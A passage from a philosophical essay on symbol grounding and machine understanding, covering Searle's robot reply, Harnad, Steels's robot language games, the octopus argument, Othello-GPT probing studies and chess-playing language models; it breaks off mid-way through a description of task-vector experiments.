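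Researchers at Yale objected to Searle's Chinese Room with what he called the robot reply. They imagined a computer inside a robot, controlling a television camera, arms and legs, so that the robot could walk, hammer nails and eat. Unlike Schank's story program, they said, this machine would have genuine understanding. Searle first answered that they had quietly given up strong AI by adding causal relations with the outside world to the program. He was right about that, but someone who never believed that a program alone was enough can agree and still think that a robot could understand.

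### Harnad's horse and zebra

Harnad also thought that symbols needed a connection to the senses, but he did not think engineers could build a complete symbol system first and plug in a camera afterwards. He proposed starting with the senses and building the symbols up from there.

His proposal depends on the difference between discriminating and identifying. Discriminating means judging whether two things are the same and, if not, how different they are. Identifying means giving a thing the response, such as a name, that is given to everything in its category. A person can see that two animals differ without knowing what either of them is.

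Harnad thought that a system needs *iconic representations* to discriminate between objects. These are analogue copies of the patterns that objects project onto the senses, such as the many shapes that horses cast on the retina. The system could compare two horses by laying one copy over the other and detecting the mismatch. But it couldn't use these copies to identify something as a horse, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. To identify horses, it needs a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things they could be confused with. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about the correct names.

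Suppose a system has learned to identify horses and stripes in this way and has a name for each. It can then use a definition made only of symbols:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who had never seen a zebra could use this definition to recognise the first one they met. The two older words connect the new word to the world, and Harnad thought that further combinations could produce the rest of a language. These definitions ultimately rest on a learned ability to sort things, unlike those in the Chinese/Chinese dictionary, which lead only to more definitions.

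Harnad did not think that sorting things into categories was enough for meaning. An iconic representation of a horse does not mean a horse any more than a camera image does, and names that only label categories are an "inert taxonomy". A system that responds "horse" to horses is not yet stating that something is a horse. Its names become symbols when it can combine them into statements about what belongs to which category. If it can also discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, Harnad would say their meanings belong to the system and not only to its interpreters. He admitted that this would not guarantee subjective meaning.

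The zebra is a convenient example because people can usually recognise one by sight. Identifying the sensory features that would combine to give "Tuesday" or "mistake" is much harder.

### From Shakey to language games

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, the artificial intelligence researcher Luc Steels (2008) asked who supplies the categories and names. If the problem were only whether a robot can use words for things it perceives, he thought, the robot Shakey had solved it in the early 1970s. Shakey could carry out commands such as "go to the next room and approach the big pyramid standing in the corner" by analysing the sentence, building a model of its surroundings from what it perceived, and making a plan.

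But Shakey's programmers had worked out how to recognise a pyramid and what counted as big. Steels concedes that Searle's criticism was partly justified, because the meanings came from people. He thinks the same of later robots that learned words from examples, since people chose the examples and took the words from an existing language. Harnad's proposed network has this weakness too if its feedback comes from a teacher who already knows what a horse is.

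Steels therefore wanted robots to develop their own categories and words. He had them play language games, an idea he took from Wittgenstein. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes a public version that opened in Antwerp in 1999. Software agents looked through movable cameras at geometric figures on a white board and played games in which they used words to refer to the figures. People could also log in over the internet and teach the agents new words.

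Later experiments used humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall, with cameras, microphones and hands. The researchers could load an agent's complete state into a robot before a game and save it afterwards, so a few robots could serve a larger population of agents.

The games vary in how much help the hearer gets. In *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents*, the speaker draws attention to an object before naming it, for example by pointing, so the hearer has only the word to learn. In the guessing game, the hearer gets the word first and has to work out which object the speaker means. *Grounded Lexicon Acquisition* (2016) uses a guessing game for spatial words, with blocks as the objects.

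### One round of the guessing game

Steels's colour version goes as follows:

1. Two robots walk up to a table with colour samples on it. One becomes the speaker at random and chooses a sample as its topic.
2. The speaker looks for a category that fits the topic and none of the other samples. If it has none, it creates one.
3. The speaker says its word for that category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables.
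4. The hearer looks up the category it associates with the word and points to the sample that fits.
5. The speaker indicates whether this was the topic. If it was not, the speaker points to the right sample.
6. Both robots adjust the scores of the words and categories they used.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that all three samples are blue and the robots measure only their brightness, on a scale from 0 to 100. The samples measure 20, 45 and 80, and the speaker chooses the one at 45 as the topic. Its only category for dark samples covers 10 to 50, which also includes the sample at 20. The speaker therefore creates a category centred on 45 and covering 35 to 55, which fits only the topic. It has no word for this category, so it makes one up and says "bolima".

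The hearer has never encountered "bolima" and cannot pick a sample, so the round fails. The speaker then points to the sample at 45. The hearer has a category from earlier games that covers 38 to 62, and only this sample fits it. The hearer associates "bolima" with that category and gives the association a score of 0.5.

Suppose the hearer later learns "wabado" from a third robot as another word for the same category, also with a score of 0.5. The next time it hears "bolima" and points to the right sample, it raises the score of "bolima" to 0.6 and lowers that of "wabado" to 0.4. When it next names that category itself, it will say "bolima". Other robots then hear the word more often and have more chances to succeed with it, so a small early lead can grow until the whole population uses one word. This can happen even though no robot can inspect another's categories and nobody chooses the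 word.

The first two robots still draw the boundaries of "bolima" differently. A sample at 60 belongs to the hearer's category but not to the speaker's. If such a sample causes a later game to fail, both robots lower the scores of what they used. Over many games, this makes their categories more alike, though never identical.

### Almost total success

Steels reports that a population of 20 agents reached "almost total success" in the colour game. Random guessing among the three samples would have succeeded one time in three. Agents that only had to tell colours apart, without using their categories to communicate, also succeeded, but their categories varied much more. So communication affected how the agents divided up the colours as well as what they called them.

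He concluded that researchers had solved the symbol grounding problem. He meant that they now understood enough to create groups of agents that develop their own symbols, grounded in their interactions with the world and each other. He did not claim that these agents could do everything people do with words.

This is an advance on Shakey. Lyre objected that AlphaGo had only functional grounding, whereas "bolima" is also connected to coloured objects and has a place in a shared practice. Unlike the production-line counter, a robot that calls a very pale sample "bolima" is wrong by the standard of how the other robots use the word, and not only by a standard that an engineer set.

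But success in the game is a limited measure of shared meaning. The two robots in the example would keep succeeding with "bolima" if nobody ever put a sample at 60 on the table. The experimenters choose the samples, and this affects what the robots learn to distinguish. As Steels says, a table with only shades of blue leads them to make very fine distinctions among blues.

### What the designers still provide

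The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi proposed a much stricter standard for a solution, which they called zero semantic commitment. In the version Müller quotes from Floridi's 2011 book, the agent may not start with any meanings, and nobody who already has meanings may supply them from outside. The agent may, however, have its own capacities and resources.

Steels's robots start with no colour words or colour categories, but their engineers programmed them with a script for the game. Under this script, the robots take turns, choose a topic and treat a match between their choices as success. The engineers also have to build in what pointing is for, since an outstretched arm helps only a hearer that already treats it as indicating something. Floridi rejects other robots because their designers built in a standard of success. He does not discuss Steels's robots, but he could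 make the same complaint about them.

Müller argues that no solution could meet the condition, including Taddeo and Floridi's own. They start with a simple machine that follows a wall, and they treat the internal states that correlate with its actions as the beginnings of meaning. To avoid assuming any meaning from the start, they insist that the machine has no goals. Müller replies that a machine with no goals is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, and there is no reason to say that its states mean anything. If the machine is trying to do something, it can succeed or fail, so it has a goal, which the condition does not allow.

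Worgan and Damper (2007), in *Symbolism and enactivism*, describe a similar practical difficulty. People who tried to build planning systems that ground all their symbols in experience still had to design in some concepts, usually space, time, and cause and effect. Animals also start with something built in, but it comes from genes that evolution shaped through contact with the environment.

Taddeo and Floridi's condition seems too strict, because an animal that inherits a tendency to treat certain things as food might fail it too. It is more useful to ask whether the designers supplied the particular meaning in question. Here they defined what counts as a topic and what counts as success, but not what "bolima" means.

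### Which grounding problem to solve

Müller thinks much of the disagreement comes from confusing an easy problem with a hard one, a distinction he borrows from Chalmers's work on consciousness. The easy problem is how to explain and reproduce the behaviour and function of meaning in artificial agents. The hard problem is how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, including the experience of understanding something. He lists Steels's work among the existing answers to the easy problem and says such robotics does not address the hard one. He recommends working on the easy problem, partly because the hard one may be badly formed.

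He also warns that a model of communication may not produce meaning, just as a model of lactation does not produce milk. But the comparison may not suit the guessing game. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) ask whether people with artificial limbs walk or only simulate walking. Presumably they walk, because walking depends on what the legs do, not what they are made of. Similarly, when one robot's word leads another to point to the right sample, information about the choice has really passed between them, so the communication is not simulated in the way that a model cow's milk is. Steels's claim is therefore reasonable for the easy problem and simple words like "bolima", as long as one doesn't take it to mean that the robots experience understanding.

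### Do cameras only deliver more symbols?

Searle's main answer to the robot reply is to imagine himself inside the robot. As before, he receives Chinese symbols and follows English rules for sending others back. He doesn't know that some of the symbols now come from the television camera, or that some of those he sends out move the robot's arms and legs. He still understands none of them. In the guessing game, he could look up the strings for three samples and send out the string that makes the loudspeaker say "bolima" without learning that the game was about colours.

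Searle grants that if a robot behaved just like a person, people would be unable to resist attributing thoughts to it. But he says they would stop if they learned that a man inside was producing the behaviour by shuffling symbols he did not understand.

This argument has the same gap as the original Chinese Room, since the robot might understand even if the man does not. Harnad's proposal also partly avoids the argument, because an analogue copy of a horse's outline is not a symbol, and the man could not replace a retina by following rules about squiggles. This defence helps Steels's robots less, because a computer processes their camera images, and the man could in principle do all of that processing by hand.

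Steels would object to the word "symbol". In some programming languages, a symbol is something close to an address in the computer's memory, while the symbols that interest philosophers are things like words and road signs. The man in the robot handles the first kind, so his failure to understand them doesn't settle whether "bolima" means anything to the robots that say it to each other.

Lerchner, who holds that computation is only a description of a physical process, gives a newer version of Searle's objection. Bishop and Nasuto explain that he divides a robot's operation into three stages. First, sensors turn light, heat or pressure into voltages, which a converter turns into digital states. The program then works on those states alone. Finally, motors turn its output into movement. When the program processes a blue sample, it has only a number, say 45, and it would run the same way if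 the number came from a recording. Lerchner calls it the "transduction fallacy" to think that operations on such numbers could produce an experiencing subject. On his account, the program is as cut off from the world as the man in the Chinese Room.

One reply is that people's nerves also deliver only signals. Cells in the eye turn light into electrical activity, and no light reaches the visual parts of the brain. If someone could reproduce that activity exactly, the brain would respond in the same way with no blue object present. So if turning light into signals removes any connection with the world, people have lost that connection too. Margaret Boden, whom Nunes and Antunes quote, thinks it is a mistake to look for understanding at this level, because people understand English and brains do not. By the same reasoning, one should ask whether the whole robot understands "bolima" rather than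 whether its program does.

Searle could answer that he attributes human understanding to the brain's causal powers, not to the passing of signals. He thinks a machine that copied only the pattern of nerve firings, for example with water pipes and valves, would lack those powers. Bishop and Nasuto would add that a living body has something at stake in what it senses. These answers may give good reasons to doubt that the robot understands, but neither shows that turning light into signals prevents it from understanding.

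Lerchner's claim that the numbers cut the program off from the world is also hard to reconcile with his view that computation is only a description. If that view is right, the robot literally contains voltages, not a 45. Light from the sample causes these voltages, and they then move the robot's arm. Bishop and Nasuto themselves say that the chain from the world through the machine and back is physical throughout, so the break occurs only in the description. Engineers are mapmakers in the sense that they calibrate the converter, but they do not decide where "bolima" ends and another colour begins.

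### From naming bottles to counting them

Suppose a population of these robots has played thousands of games with bottles, jars and workers' sleeves, and has settled on "tovali" as its word for bottles. The bottling plant replaces its lamp and sensor with one of the robots. Engineers connect it to the old register, which now goes up by one whenever something that fits the robot's category for "tovali" passes. The robot ignores a sleeve and counts two touching bottles as two. The case that its states are about bottles, and not about interruptions of a beam, is much stronger than it was for the old counter, and does not depend entirely on what the plant's staff want to know.

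But the robot would not know from this that its task is counting bottles. "Tovali" refers to what is on the belt, not to what the robot is supposed to do about it. The robot would have the same word and category if the engineers had connected it to an arm that sweeps bottles off the belt, or to nothing at all.

Steels's robots are an example of this. They became almost perfect at the guessing game while they had words only for colours. They had no word for "speaker" or "success", and no category that separated naming colours from anything else they might have been doing. The robots did not work out the engineers' script from experience and could not tell each other about it, though one could say that the script represents the game, much as a test for checkmate represents the aim of chess.

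People can also know a task without having a grounded word for the things it involves. A clerk who has never seen a grommet, and could not recognise one, can still know that she has to count the grommets listed on a pile of delivery notes. Harnad could explain her case, since she has many other grounded words, but it still shows that knowing one is counting things is different from being able to recognise them.

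Carrying out a task may not require symbols. Worgan and Damper put artificial agents in a grid of cells that switched between alive and dead by fixed rules. Each agent had to keep the proportion of live cells at a level the designers chose. A well-designed agent that only reacted to its surroundings did as well as one that stored symbols and planned ahead.

Robots might learn a word for counting, since part of the activity is visible. Two robots could watch a third move one bead for each bottle that passed and a fourth stack bottles in a crate, then invent words to distinguish the two activities. To recognise its own task, the robot at the plant would then have to apply the word for counting to itself and its register.

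That might still not be enough, because moving beads in time with a conveyor belt is counting only if the number is meant to be correct. Steels points out that perception alone will never ground some words, such as "holy water". Similarly, a machine that is there to count bottles may look no different from one that merely clicks as they pass. The robot's response when something went wrong would be better evidence. If it knew its task, it might go back to check for bottles that passed while its camera was dirty, or ask whether a broken one counts, but it could use "tovali" perfectly without doing either.

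## Models trained only on lists of moves

Steels's robots could look at the samples they were naming, but a basic language model receives only text. It is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of that text. If it is trained on chess games written as "e4 e5 Nf3", it never sees a board, a piece or a statement of the rules. Researchers have trained small networks in this way to find out whether they learn to represent the board anyway.

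### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, mainly what a speaker intends to communicate. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute began with a blog post and a long discussion on Twitter in 2018.

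In their best-known example, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus can imitate B in small talk. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can send "Cool idea, great job!" because B often answered similar messages that way. Then an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have no useful answer. They sent a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give better advice,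 but developers also train them on people's ratings and often on images, so their success does not directly refute an argument about systems trained only on form.

Bender and Koller make the same point about computer code. Suppose a model is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub but is given no information about what any program does when it runs. They say the model could not work out a program's output, because the text of the code does not include that information.

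One reply is that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, which state the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Another reply is that enough text would prepare the octopus for anything A might say. Bender and Koller answer that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

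This last answer assumes that the alternative to understanding is memorising. If a regular process produces the messages, the best way to predict them may be to work out the process. Lists of moves are a good test of whether networks do this, because researchers know the process exactly. A board position also seems to be something that messages can be about, since Bender and Koller allow that people can communicate about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems.

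### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello, which is simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

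The researchers label rows with letters and columns with numbers. At the start, D4 and E5 hold black discs and D5 and E4 hold white ones. If Black plays C5, the disc on D5 turns black, and White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. C6 is legal because it traps the disc on D5 between C6 and White's disc on E4. The network, called Othello-GPT, has to predict White's possible replies from the single token "C5". Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and the tokens don't indicate that C4 is next to C5.

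Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. They checked how often the network's first choice of move was illegal in games it had not seen. The rate was 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 0.01 per cent for the synthetic one, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

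Memorising does not explain this. The researchers trained another version on synthetic games, leaving out every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of the possibilities. It still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

### Finding the board with probes

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. They used linear probes, like those for AlphaZero, and slightly more complex ones with two layers. As a control, they trained the same probes on a network with random settings, since even that retains some information about the moves. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer:

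| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The trained network must have done most of the computation needed to work out the board from the moves. A two-layer probe is itself a small neural network and might have done this computation instead, but on the random network it did hardly better than the linear probe.

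Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had done badly. The synthetic version records discs mainly as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Nanda and colleagues call these categories "mine" and "yours". A linear probe for black and white would have to reverse its answer every turn, which a fixed sum of weighted numbers cannot easily do. With the new categories, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white.

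Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against assuming that a network uses the categories people find natural. It also matters for the older argument about labels, because the voltages of a logic gate fit AND and OR equally well, while Othello-GPT's activity fits one description of the board much more simply than another. The word "mine" is misleading in one respect, because the network predicts both players' moves and has no side of its own. The same disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next.

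### Changing the board inside the network

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the Othello result by imagining an animal that calls out moves, nearly all of them legal, while you play. You then find that it has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board. This suggests that the animal bases its calls on the seeds, but it might be arranging them for some other reason. You could test this by moving a seed and seeing whether the next call changes.

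Li and colleagues did the equivalent with Othello-GPT:

1. Give the network the moves of an unfinished game.
2. Choose a square, and adjust the network's activity until the probe reports a different disc there.
3. Repeat the adjustment in each later layer, because information from before the change would otherwise correct it.
4. Compare the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

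Suppose Black has opened with C5, and we change the network's internal record of D5 from black back to white. On that board, White could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but not C6. If the network relies on the record, it should predict those five moves, even though the only move in its input is C5. No legal game could produce this position, because Black's first move always turns a disc over.

The researchers tested 1,000 positions that can occur in legal play and 1,000 that cannot. If the altered board allowed five moves, for example, they took the network's five likeliest moves and counted both the illegal ones and the legal ones it had missed. With no change to its activity, the network averaged 2.68 errors in the possible positions and 2.59 in the impossible ones. After the change, these averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

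This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone. The predictions changed as the rules of Othello require, whereas changing a record that had nothing to do with choosing moves should have had no effect or spoiled the predictions at random. The impossible positions are particularly convincing because the network could not have learned what to do in them from a similar game. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding a fixed direction to the network's activity. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

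The altered record is also a clear case of misrepresentation, because it is wrong about the actual game and leads to exactly the mistakes someone would make if they believed D5 was white.

The internal board explains only part of what the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Almost every empty square is legal late in the game, so the network may be using a shortcut. But changing the internal board still changed the network's predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses more than one method.

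### Chess transcripts

Li and colleagues took the idea for Othello-GPT from work by Shubham Toshniwal and others, who trained a language model on chess games and found that it predicted legal moves with high accuracy. Toshniwal's group concluded from these predictions that the model was tracking the board, but did not look for a representation of the board inside the network.

Toshniwal's model used a notation that gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so "Nf3" becomes "g1f3", without the N for knight. After "g1", the model can reliably predict a legal destination only if it has kept track of which piece is on g1 and what blocks its way. In 2024 Adam Karvonen also used probes and argued that chess models have internal boards that match the real one.

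By then there was reason to doubt that a high rate of legal moves, or even a successful probe, showed that a model understood the whole game.

### Do two routes lead to the same board?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate the problem with a version of Connect Four in which each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs and players continue until the board is full. A player may drop a disc into any column that has room. A program that chose columns at random and kept no record of the game would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

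They therefore proposed two tests. The compression test uses different sequences that lead to the same position. In chess, "e4 e5 Nf3" and "Nf3 e5 e4" give the same board, so a model that tracks the board should accept the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal in only one of them.

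Their main example was models trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always predicted a legal turn, and a probe could usually identify the junction they had reached. But the street map implied by their routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. One model produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time, but only 6 per cent of its routes were valid when the researchers replaced 10 per cent of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

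Vafa and colleagues also tested both versions of Othello-GPT. A perfect score on the first two tests is 1:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction | Games still legal after random changes to 10% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

The synthetic version of the Othello model, which gave the best results with probes, passed nearly perfectly. Of the Othello models, only the championship version lacked a coherent representation of the game, though people often cite this work as showing that such models lack one in general.

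The championship version failed partly because of the games it was trained on. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so their games provide little evidence for telling a terrible move from an illegal one. The order of moves might also reveal something about the players that helps predict their next moves, in which case it would be sensible to treat two routes to the same board differently. But the result in the last column is still a failure, because a person who knew the rules of Othello would make legal moves even after an odd move by the opponent.

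### What the later studies concluded

Work since 2025 has supported both sides. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. They report that all seven came to represent the layout of the board in very similar ways, and they consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided. The similarity makes it less likely that the internal board was peculiar to one network.

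*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion by giving models a small amount of new information and studying how they extrapolated from it. The Othello models tended to rely on which moves were legal next. Two boards can differ in many discs and still allow the same moves, so a model may represent the whole board but generalise only from the moves it allows. This is understandable, since training had rewarded the models only for predicting the next move.

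Other researchers have asked how the network computes the board. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot keep one board and update it after each move, as a person would, because it has only eight layers and would need one for each of up to 60 moves. It has to work out the board from the whole list each time. A 2024 post on LessWrong, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", argued that it does so with a collection of separate rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which are chains of simple questions about the game, to describe parts of the network.

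A network can rely on a patchwork of rules and still have an internal board. If many small rules together give the right contents for nearly every square, and the network uses the result to choose moves, that result represents the board even if the method is untidy. The patchwork matters if it fails in unfamiliar positions, where a general rule would still work.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such failures in chess. They trained 24 models on six collections of games, using four training methods. The models trained on the largest collections made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary test games. At the lower rate, a model that makes 75 moves in a game will still make an illegal one in about one game in six.

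They then had another program play White against each model, always choosing the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. A model is *sound* if it never replies illegally to a legal sequence of moves, and none of the 24 was. The attack succeeded in 97 per cent of games against a model trained in the usual way on 10 million random games. Against a similar model trained on 16 million games between people, it succeeded in just under 40 per cent of games from familiar openings, but in 86 per cent after 60 random legal moves.

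Soundness is a very strict standard. Most people would attempt an illegal move at some point if they played a thousand games of chess without seeing the board, but we would not say they had no idea of the position. Another of Balogh and Jelasity's results is harder to reconcile with understanding the rules. Their training games were at most 150 moves long, and many of the models suddenly became unreliable once a game exceeded that length. The rules of chess do not change at that point, so someone who understood them would still know how the pieces move.

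Balogh and Jelasity also question whether the models use the boards that probes find in them. They chose White's moves to make the probe as inaccurate as possible, but this often caused few illegal replies. In models trained on the largest collections, most of the illegal moves that the attack caused were also illegal on the board that the probe decoded. So the model usually had the information it needed to avoid the mistake, much as KataGo's network registered a ring of stones it went on to lose. Training a model to output the board as well as predict moves hardly helped.

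They conclude that the boards have no causal role in most of their models. This conclusion may be too strong, because they read the board only from the last layer, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move. Li and colleagues got their best results in Othello when they began altering the network's internal state halfway through its layers. A chess model could use its board in the middle layers and still retain a copy at the end. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) tests chess models on sequences alone, which avoids such questions but cannot show which internal states produced the answers.

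### A board without a game

The version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games represents the board state. Probes can find this representation, editing it changes the predicted moves to match the edited board, and the network passes the tests of coherence. The case is weaker for chess models and for models trained on expert games, which seem to have a partial representation of the board that fails when play becomes unusual.

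This is a problem for the argument about Java. An Othello transcript is like a program whose output is a board, and the network learned to run it without ever seeing that output. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board. The players' moves therefore contained information about the board, as unit tests contain information about code, and nobody had to equip the network to interpret it.

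The result is weaker evidence against the octopus argument. If A and B had played Othello over the cable, the octopus could have learned to take B's place. But the moves and rules of Othello determine the state of the board, whereas messages about coconuts do not determine what a coconut is in the same way. The debate about reference in general-purpose language models is partly about whether a much larger body of text could do so.

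Othello-GPT also could not have learned meaning in Bender and Koller's main sense from the synthetic games, because a program chose the moves at random and nobody intended to communicate anything by them. The network learned the hidden state of the process that produced the moves, which is more than the form of the text but less than what a speaker means.

The internal board also doesn't show that the network represents Othello as a game. The synthetic version is almost exactly like Dummett's example of someone who knows every legal move but not that players try to win. Its training games contained no attempts to win, and its predictions depend almost entirely on the discs that make a move legal. The championship version's predictions depend on more of the board, presumably because good players' moves do. But it learned to predict those moves, and would learn to predict a blunder just as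 readily if good players usually made it.

One sign that a network represented its strings as Othello would be an internal state that distinguished them from other kinds of strings. A network trained on both Othello games and instructions for a strip of lamps, written with the same 60 tokens, might develop such a state because the two kinds of list would continue differently. The state would not have helped Othello-GPT predict moves, because every list it received was an Othello game.

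## General-purpose models that are told their task

Unlike Othello-GPT, a general-purpose language model learns from many kinds of text, such as recipes, Java programs, chess games and philosophy papers, and has to continue each kind differently. Its users also tell it what to do in ordinary words. If someone asks it in the middle of a chess game what it is doing, it will answer that it is playing chess. It can also explain what the game is for or adjust its play for a child.

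In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) call dedicated chess programs "silent experts" because they play better than any human but give no reasons for their moves. For years, language models could talk fluently about chess but often could not finish a game.

### How well language models play

According to *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), an early chess model based on GPT-2 lost every game against Stockfish at its weakest setting, because it kept making illegal moves. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much better in 2023, with an estimated Elo rating of about 1750. (On the Elo scale, a player who is 400 points stronger than an opponent should score about 91 per cent against them.)

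In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) set an easier test. On each turn, a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of the legal moves, or make a move. Its opponent chose legal moves at random. The 15 models trained to reason at length before answering won 45.4 per cent of their games on average. The other 29 won 0.7 per cent. They lost 71.9 per cent of their games by failing to follow the instructions, for example by giving no valid move in three attempts, although they could have asked for the list. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at one setting, but at a lower setting its rating against a chess engine was only about 758.

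Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for leading models in August 2025. The Spectator called the play "woeful" but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. By April 2026, The Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as the new leader on Saplin's leaderboard with a rating of 1511, about twice o3's.

Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against engines of different strengths, with ratings on the scale of the chess site Lichess. They also built their own model, Queen, which contains part of the chess engine Leela. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives the figure for Leela's network.

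| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network | 2987 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a rating of 1511 in one test and 2201 in another. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) cites a third, lower rating of 1149 from a site called ChessBench, though a language model wrote the summary that contains it. These ratings are not directly comparable because the tests use different scales and give the models different amounts of help.

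Giving a model a list of legal moves can help it a great deal. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without such a list. In the 2025 version of the paper, one reasoning model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, chose illegal moves 0.3 per cent of the time with the list and 8.7 per cent without it. None of the 13 models in the published version beat an engine that plays like a human amateur. The best models of late 2025 also did poorly on hard positions. When Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) first appeared, no leading model had solved as many as 40 per cent of its 100 puzzles, while the best two of five human players solved 75 per cent of a sample.

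The old contrast therefore no longer accurately describes what the best models can do, but it still helps us ask what would count as knowing the task.

### Playing without explaining, and explaining without playing

A chess engine's inability to recognise when a position falls outside the game is better evidence of ignorance than its inability to say what it is doing, since a sheepdog can't say what it is doing either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a position with a white pawn on the first row, which no legal game can reach because White's pawns start on the second row and never move backwards. Stockfish's evaluation still put White ahead by about five pawns.

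Several language models also evaluated the invalid position. GPT-5.1 put White 2.5 pawns ahead, and DeepSeek Chat declared a certain win and left the space for an error message empty. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position and correctly gave the pawn as the reason. That answer treats the question as one about chess, where a position must meet certain conditions before it can be evaluated. But an ordinary chess library also rejects the position by running a fixed check, so the answer alone is weak evidence of understanding.

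A good explanation from a model may also be weaker evidence of understanding than one from a person, because the model has read so many explanations. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but then often failed to apply the ones they had just defined. In one example, GPT-4o explains which lines of a poem must rhyme and then supplies a word that doesn't rhyme. A person who could give the definition would rarely fail in that way, so asking for definitions is a more informative test of students than of language models.

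Queen combines both kinds of system. Leela's network processes the position, and a small language model is trained to interpret the network's internal activity and write out a move with reasons. Its training began with questions such as which pieces stand on a certain column. To test whether Queen merely reports Leela's choice and makes up reasons for it, Bhaskar and colleagues used 1,000 positions with at least five good moves. Queen chose a different move from Leela in 538 of them.

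This doesn't show that Queen's written reasons explain its choice. Queen plays chess much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its explanations were apparently less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored Queen's use of chess ideas 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61. It may have favoured its own explanations, but Bhaskar and colleagues agree that Queen can describe tactical patterns that are not on the board.

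They also removed Leela's network from an early version of Queen rated 1782. (Novaknown's headline suggests that they did this to the finished model.) The remaining language model still received a complete list of the pieces and their squares, but it lost all 32 games. It could presumably still have said that it was playing chess. So a system can have the right word for its task even when the states that would let it do the task well are missing or belong to another part of the system.

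### Extracting a task from a network

A language model may also represent a task that nobody has named. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", it will usually continue with "Lima". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the prompt without any change to its weights. Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), asked whether the examples put the network into a state that stands for the task itself. Their method works as follows:

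1. Give the model several examples of the task, followed by an unrelated query such as "Kenya →".
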